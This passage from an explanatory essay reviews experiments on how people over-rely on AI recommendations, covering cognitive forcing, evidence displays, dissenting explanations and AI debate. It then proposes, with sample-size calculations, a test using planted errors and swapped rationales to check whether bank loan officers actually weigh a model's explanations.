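Rationales wouldn't necessarily do more harm in a real job than in an experiment. If an officer approves 98% of wrong recommendations because the model is nearly always right, even the most persuasive rationale can raise that rate by only two percentage points. A rationale that makes errors easier to find could then do far more good than a placebo rationale could do harm. Experiments in which the model often errs may therefore underestimate the share of mistakes reviewers accept and overestimate how much of that is due to explanations.

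Using frequent errors lets researchers run much smaller studies. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting that rationales raise acceptance of wrong outputs from 50% to 75%, they need about 58 wrong outputs with rationales and 58 without. That takes about 230 reviews in total if half the outputs are wrong, but about 11,600 if 1% are wrong. A bank with many loan officers normally handles that many cases, and could learn more quickly by adding cases with known errors or swapped rationales to the officers' queues.

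## Review procedures that make an explanation's content count

A bank whose loan officers accept too many wrong AI recommendations can change what the officers see, or the order in which they see it. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly on members of the public. Some reduced overreliance, but later experiments often found smaller benefits or none, so the bank needs a way to test any change on its own staff.

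### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means making people think about a case before they can accept an answer. It comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make doctors pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried it on 199 online workers. Each person looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both. On a quarter of the questions, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

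With the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion immediately, along with estimates of how much carbohydrate each substitute would save and how similar it would taste. There were three forcing designs. People either made their own choice first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. These are the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

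| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | — | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were correct about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing, so forcing may have led them to miss some right answers. Measured on the complete answer (both choices), people followed wrong suggestions 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, which isn't a significant difference.

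According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. They did find the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they didn't trust the AI significantly less and were about as willing to use the system often. The correlations are better evidence of a trade-off, since people who trusted the AI more did worse on questions where it was wrong.

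Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, these people's complete answers were correct 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. Everyone else was correct 6% of the time with forcing and 3% without, which is not a significant improvement. But both groups improved by about 20 percentage points on the first choice alone, so it is too early to conclude that less motivated officers would benefit less from forcing.

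Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by changing how much effort thinking takes. An officer who has had to reach her own decision has already done much of the work of checking the AI's.

### Errors that the person and the AI share

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found a weakness in this approach. Their participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one of three experiments, 86 people did one part of the task with the AI's answer on screen from the start. In another part, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs.

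When they did see a disagreement, people used it well. The published percentages imply that they switched to the AI's answer about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. But people often made the same mistake as the AI, and then no disagreement appeared. Converting the figures to shares of the AI's right and wrong answers gives:

| | AI's answer shown at once | Own answer first |
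|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right answer | 6% | 4% |
| Saw a wrong answer and accepted it | 28% | 12% |
| Made the same mistake without seeing the AI's answer | — | 26% |
| Ended up with the AI's wrong answer | 28% | 38% |

Deciding first reduced overreliance in the usual sense but let more of the AI's errors through. Perhaps people took less care over their first answer because they expected the AI to point out mistakes. Overall accuracy was about the same with both methods, and higher than without the AI.

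A bank that used this method would need someone to recheck a sample of the cases where the officer and the model agreed. Otherwise nobody would look again at the errors they share.

Kokje and colleagues also let people choose whether to see the AI's answer. People asked for it in about 27% of cases and then tended to follow it. Their overall accuracy was no better than when they always saw the answer.

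### Forcing people to question a plan

Later experiments tried to get people to think about particular parts of an AI's reasoning. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. GPT-4o had written a step-by-step plan and a draft for each. Three of the plans contained a plausible planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

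One group answered quiz questions about what the plan assumed. Another answered "what if" questions, picking the most important step and considering what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth got no questions. Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the "what if" group, a significant difference (p = .008), but neither group differed significantly from the group that got no questions. The abstract's claim that the assumption questions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore hard to accept as it stands.

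In the paper's raw results, the assumption group was the most accurate, and everyone did worse on plans with errors. The regression model reverses both findings, which suggests that someone may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. If so, the questions about assumptions may have improved accuracy compared with no questions, but only a corrected analysis could settle this.

People rated the two exercises combined as the most helpful, but the combination didn't significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, the questions led some to return to source material they had skipped.

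A simpler way to make people think is to turn the explanation into a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry and colleagues found that people recognised logically flawed statements better when an AI asked a question about the reasoning than when it explained the flaw. A loan system could ask, "Does this applicant's pay slip support the income figure?" instead of stating that it does. The question would have to change with the case, though, or loan officers would soon answer it without checking.

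### Putting the evidence next to the answer

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticises cognitive forcing because it still centres on the AI's recommendation. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds for an explanation gets no help assessing the alternatives. An obvious remedy is to show people evidence they can judge for themselves.

In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence*, 208 people each assessed eight claims. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict, how certain the AI was, and two boxes that opened to show the documents it had used. They then chose between using the verdict and doing more research. The AI was wrong about half the claims.

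One group read reasons for the AI's verdict, and another read reasons for its uncertainty. The third group read a placebic explanation, which the researchers call "no explanation". It only restated the result, for example that the AI had judged the claim false with 31% certainty.

| | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated result | 73% | 36% | 83% |
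| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The type of explanation did not significantly affect whether people used the verdict. In all three groups, people used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. But compared with restating the result, giving reasons for the verdict could plausibly have changed overreliance by anything from a 4-point fall to a 12-point rise, even before accounting for each person judging several claims.

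People were much less likely to open all the documents when the explanation gave real reasons (last column). Some probably thought the explanation was enough, because it quoted or summarised the documents. Skipping documents did no detectable harm in this experiment, but if a model's summary left out an inconvenient sentence, people who read only the summary would miss it.

Only three people never opened a document. By contrast, people in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked the references for only about 10% of answers. The difference may have arisen because the documents were part of the page, so nobody had to follow a link. The documents were also short and central to the task, and participants were told to treat them as reasonably reliable.

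Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show that evidence improves decisions. The best support for that claim is Kim and colleagues' finding that clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

For a loan, the rationale "her existing debts take up 45% of her income" should appear beside the relevant lines of the credit report and pay slip, so that the officer can compare the numbers in seconds. But the model shouldn't choose all the evidence. If it shows the March pay slip and leaves out the letter about unpaid leave, the officer will be misled even though every figure is correct. Ordinary software could always show the last six months of pay and any recent letters, whatever the model cites.

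### Showing the case against

A reviewer could also read an argument that the AI is wrong. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) studied this in *Dissenting Explanations*, where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular review. Showing people the explanation for the opposite verdict reduced their overreliance on the AI without lowering their overall accuracy. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, people also accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides than when they saw a one-sided explanation.

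In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges couldn't. Debaters could support their claims with quotations, which software checked against the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

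In an earlier experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish and colleagues (2022) showed people arguments for a right answer and a wrong one, followed by counter-arguments. People did about as well without the arguments or counter-arguments.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on more kinds of task, with AI models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer, right or wrong. They also did better with debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but the results were mixed when both had the same information.

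A loan officer can open the applicant's file, so her situation is closer to the tasks with mixed results. But if the file runs to 80 pages and she has two minutes, she is in practice in the same position as a judge who hasn't read the story. Debaters might help her by pointing to the pages that matter.

A model asked for objections will always produce some. If the objections to right recommendations are as convincing as those to wrong ones, they will make the officer stricter without helping her find errors. Before adding them, the bank could have officers read objections to 100 right and 100 wrong recommendations and mark the convincing ones. If officers marked about the same share in both groups, the objections would be little better than a placebo. Each objection should also cite a page, so the officer can check it as she would the rationale.

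### A separate warning about unusual cases

Some recommendations are wrong because the input is strange. Lukassen and colleagues' AI judges accepted most forecasts based on falsified electricity data, and the explanations made them more willing to do so. Software that compared each input with past data could have flagged a winter reading that was far too low, without using the forecast or the explanation.

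A bank could show the officer a similar warning, such as "This applicant's recorded income is four times last year's," before the rationale. An officer who read a fluent rationale first might not notice that the income was odd. The related experiments give only limited reason to expect this proposal to work.

Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong, and the warning appears on half of those and on 5% of the right ones. About 17% of the recommendations with a warning would then be wrong, compared with 1% of the rest, so an officer with limited time could focus on those with a warning. These figures are invented, and the warning would be far less useful if it appeared much more often on right recommendations.

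In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments with medical decisions and found that warning people about AI errors made them less likely to adopt an AI's bias. But the warnings were about AI errors in general, so people couldn't tell from them which case to examine.

Warnings about particular cases have worked less well. One of the ordinary designs in the meal experiment added a message about the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showed healthcare staff forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need, each with a range to indicate uncertainty. The staff often misread the ranges, and the ranges also made them less confident in their decisions.

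A warning can itself act as a placebo. In *Show me the evidence*, people used the AI's verdict 63% of the time when its stated certainty was high and 47% of the time when it was low. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at both levels, which meant that its stated certainty couldn't help people judge whether a verdict was right.

A warning should name the odd fact rather than give a score, and the bank should check how often flagged cases turn out to be wrong. It should also keep warnings rare, because people stop noticing messages that appear constantly, such as browser security warnings.

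### A placebo test of the procedure

None of these experiments can tell a bank whether its own officers weigh what they read. The bank can find out with a version of the three-arm design. It takes a set of recommendations that it knows to be right or wrong and randomly assigns each review to one of three conditions:

- the recommendation without a rationale
- the recommendation with the model's real rationale
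- the recommendation with a rationale from another case

The bank then compares how often officers approve right and wrong recommendations in each condition. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Right recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | 85% | 50% |
| Swapped rationale | 91% | 60% |
| Real rationale | 92% | 59% |

Here, real rationales raise officers' approval of wrong recommendations by 9 percentage points, and rationales swapped in from other people's files have almost the same effect, so the content hardly matters. If the procedure worked, real rationales might lower approval of wrong recommendations to 40%, and swapped ones would give officers a reason to look more closely.

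The bank can't find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it should use errors it can verify, such as the model misreading a pay slip or counting a debt the applicant had already cleared. Past errors that someone caught later are best because they come with the rationale the model actually wrote. If there are too few, the bank can create errors by altering correct recommendations, but officers may find these easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

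AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammography examinations alone, then with an AI, and then with the AI and heatmaps. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, a change that mattered but was still plausible. The radiologists followed the wrong ratings often enough to cause concern, though six readers are too few to show how common this is. They also saw the heatmaps last, so we can't separate any effect of the heatmaps from the effect of having already read the same images.

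### Choosing the fake rationales

A careless swap makes the test too easy. If the officer is reading about a nurse with a car loan and the rationale mentions a restaurant's falling profits, she will notice the mismatch without evaluating the reasoning. A good result would then show only that officers glance at the text. Lukassen and colleagues' swapped explanations have the same limitation when they quote figures that obviously don't match the week in question.

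The bank should therefore swap rationales between cases with the same recommendation and the same kind of applicant. "Refuse, because her existing debts take up 45% of her income" could fit many files. An officer has to look up the true figure to discover that it is 20%, so the swap tests whether officers check the rationale against the file.

Even a careful swap can't show whether the mere presence of a rationale affects the officer, because the swapped rationale contains false details that she might believe or catch. To test this, the bank needs a fourth condition with plausible text that gives no specific reason for the decision: "The application was assessed against the bank's affordability criteria and did not meet the required standard." The text should match the real rationales in length and tone. If it raises approval of wrong recommendations as much as a real rationale does, officers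 are probably responding to the mere presence of a rationale.

Officers also need a way to respond to a bad rationale for a good recommendation. An officer who rejects the recommendation may object only to the rationale. A button for reporting a faulty rationale would let officers record that objection separately. The button should be optional, because asking about the rationale on every case would make officers read more closely than they normally do.

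### How many reviews the test needs

Suppose the bank wants to detect a fall in approval of wrong recommendations from 50% to 40%. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong recommendations in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.10² ≈ 385.

Three conditions need 1,155 wrong recommendations, and a fourth brings the total to 1,540. If test items make up 2% of the queue, the three-condition test will take about 58,000 reviews. Fifty officers who each review 60 cases a day would finish in about four weeks.

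That calculation treats every review as independent. But each of the fifty officers would judge about 23 test items, and judgments by the same officer tend to be alike. If each officer stays in a single condition, the bank should multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of test items per officer and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same officer. With 23 items and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 3.2. Each condition would then need about 1,230 reviews by 54 officers.

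Giving every officer a mixture of conditions avoids most of this increase, because a lenient officer is lenient in all of them. But an officer who notices one swapped rationale may distrust the real ones that follow. Reusing the same few wrong recommendations would also make the results less reliable, since one of them might be unusually easy to catch.

Showing that two conditions are practically the same takes more data. If approval is around 50% and there is truly no difference between real and swapped rationales, the bank would need about 1,700 wrong recommendations per condition to have an 80% chance of showing that the approval rates are within 5 percentage points of each other.

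The bank should run the test in the officers' normal queue rather than in a workshop. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, point out that experiments usually give people a long series of decisions, which may itself make them complacent. Loan officers make a long series of decisions in their normal work, so a short workshop would miss any complacency this causes.

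### Planted test items at airports

Airports already test baggage screeners this way. Software called threat image projection inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it through, a message tells them the threat was artificial. The airport gets a record of how many of these threats each screener caught, and screeners see threats more often than they otherwise would.

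Laboratory work gives some reason to think that brief practice with feedback keeps people alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and people then kept finding rare targets even without feedback.

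After the practice, people needed less evidence before they reported a target, but they were no better at telling targets from clutter. The equivalent in a bank would be officers who reject more recommendations, both wrong and right. The benefit is also hard to confirm at real airports, because nobody has a full count of the weapons that screeners miss.

If 1% of the model's recommendations are wrong, adding test items equal to 2% of the normal queue would raise the share of wrong recommendations that officers see to about 3%, so errors would still be rare. The experiments suggest also holding occasional short sessions in which perhaps half the cases contain an error and officers learn the answer right after each case.

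Officers should know in advance that the queue contains test items, though not which ones. Someone would eventually discover secret tests, which would damage trust between the bank and its staff. Knowing about the tests may make officers more careful, so the results will reflect how they work when they expect tests. This is a problem if the bank tests for a month and then stops, but much less of one if it keeps the test items permanently.

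The bank also shouldn't judge individual officers on a few items. If an officer approves about half of 23 wrong recommendations, the 95% confidence interval for her true approval rate runs from roughly 30% to 70%.

Test items must never affect a real applicant. The safest source is copies of closed files with the names and account numbers changed. The bank's software should tag these copies, keep the tag hidden from officers, and block any letter, payment or credit record that would normally follow. Swapped rationales should appear only on these copies, because a false reason on a live case could lead to a wrong decision or end up in the applicant's letter.

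Test items that make up 2% of the queue would add about one case a day for an officer who reviews 60. Forcing would take more time, since a 30-second wait on every case would add up to half an hour a day, so the bank may want to reserve it for large loans or cases with a warning.

### A model procedure

The steps below combine these measures for loan review.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Software flags anything unusual in the application. | Inferred. General warnings about AI error have helped, but a message about low confidence did not. |
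| 2. The officer looks at the main documents and records a provisional decision. | Tested on the public. Forcing reduced overreliance in the meal task, but later results are mixed. |
| 3. The officer sees the recommendation and rationale, with the relevant documents beside them. | Partly tested. People opened documents placed next to a claim, and clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers in another experiment. |
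| 4. If the officer and the model disagree, or the loan is large, a second model presents the case against the recommendation, with page references. | Tested in other tasks, with mixed results. |
| 5. The officer makes a final decision and cites the document that supports it. | Inferred from the evidence on forcing and on checkable explanations. |
| 6. A second officer rechecks a sample of cases where the first officer and the model agreed. | Inferred from the shared errors in the face-matching experiment. |
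| 7. The queue contains known errors, with real, swapped, empty or no rationales. | Inferred. Airports use planted items, and experiments have used each kind of rationale. |

Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and the benefits of the steps may not add up. In the writing experiment, Ghosh and colleagues found that two forcing exercises together did no better than the questions about assumptions alone. A bank could begin with steps 3 and 7, which slow officers down the least, and introduce the others one at a time for a randomly chosen half of its staff. If that half didn't approve fewer wrong recommendations, the bank could drop the step.
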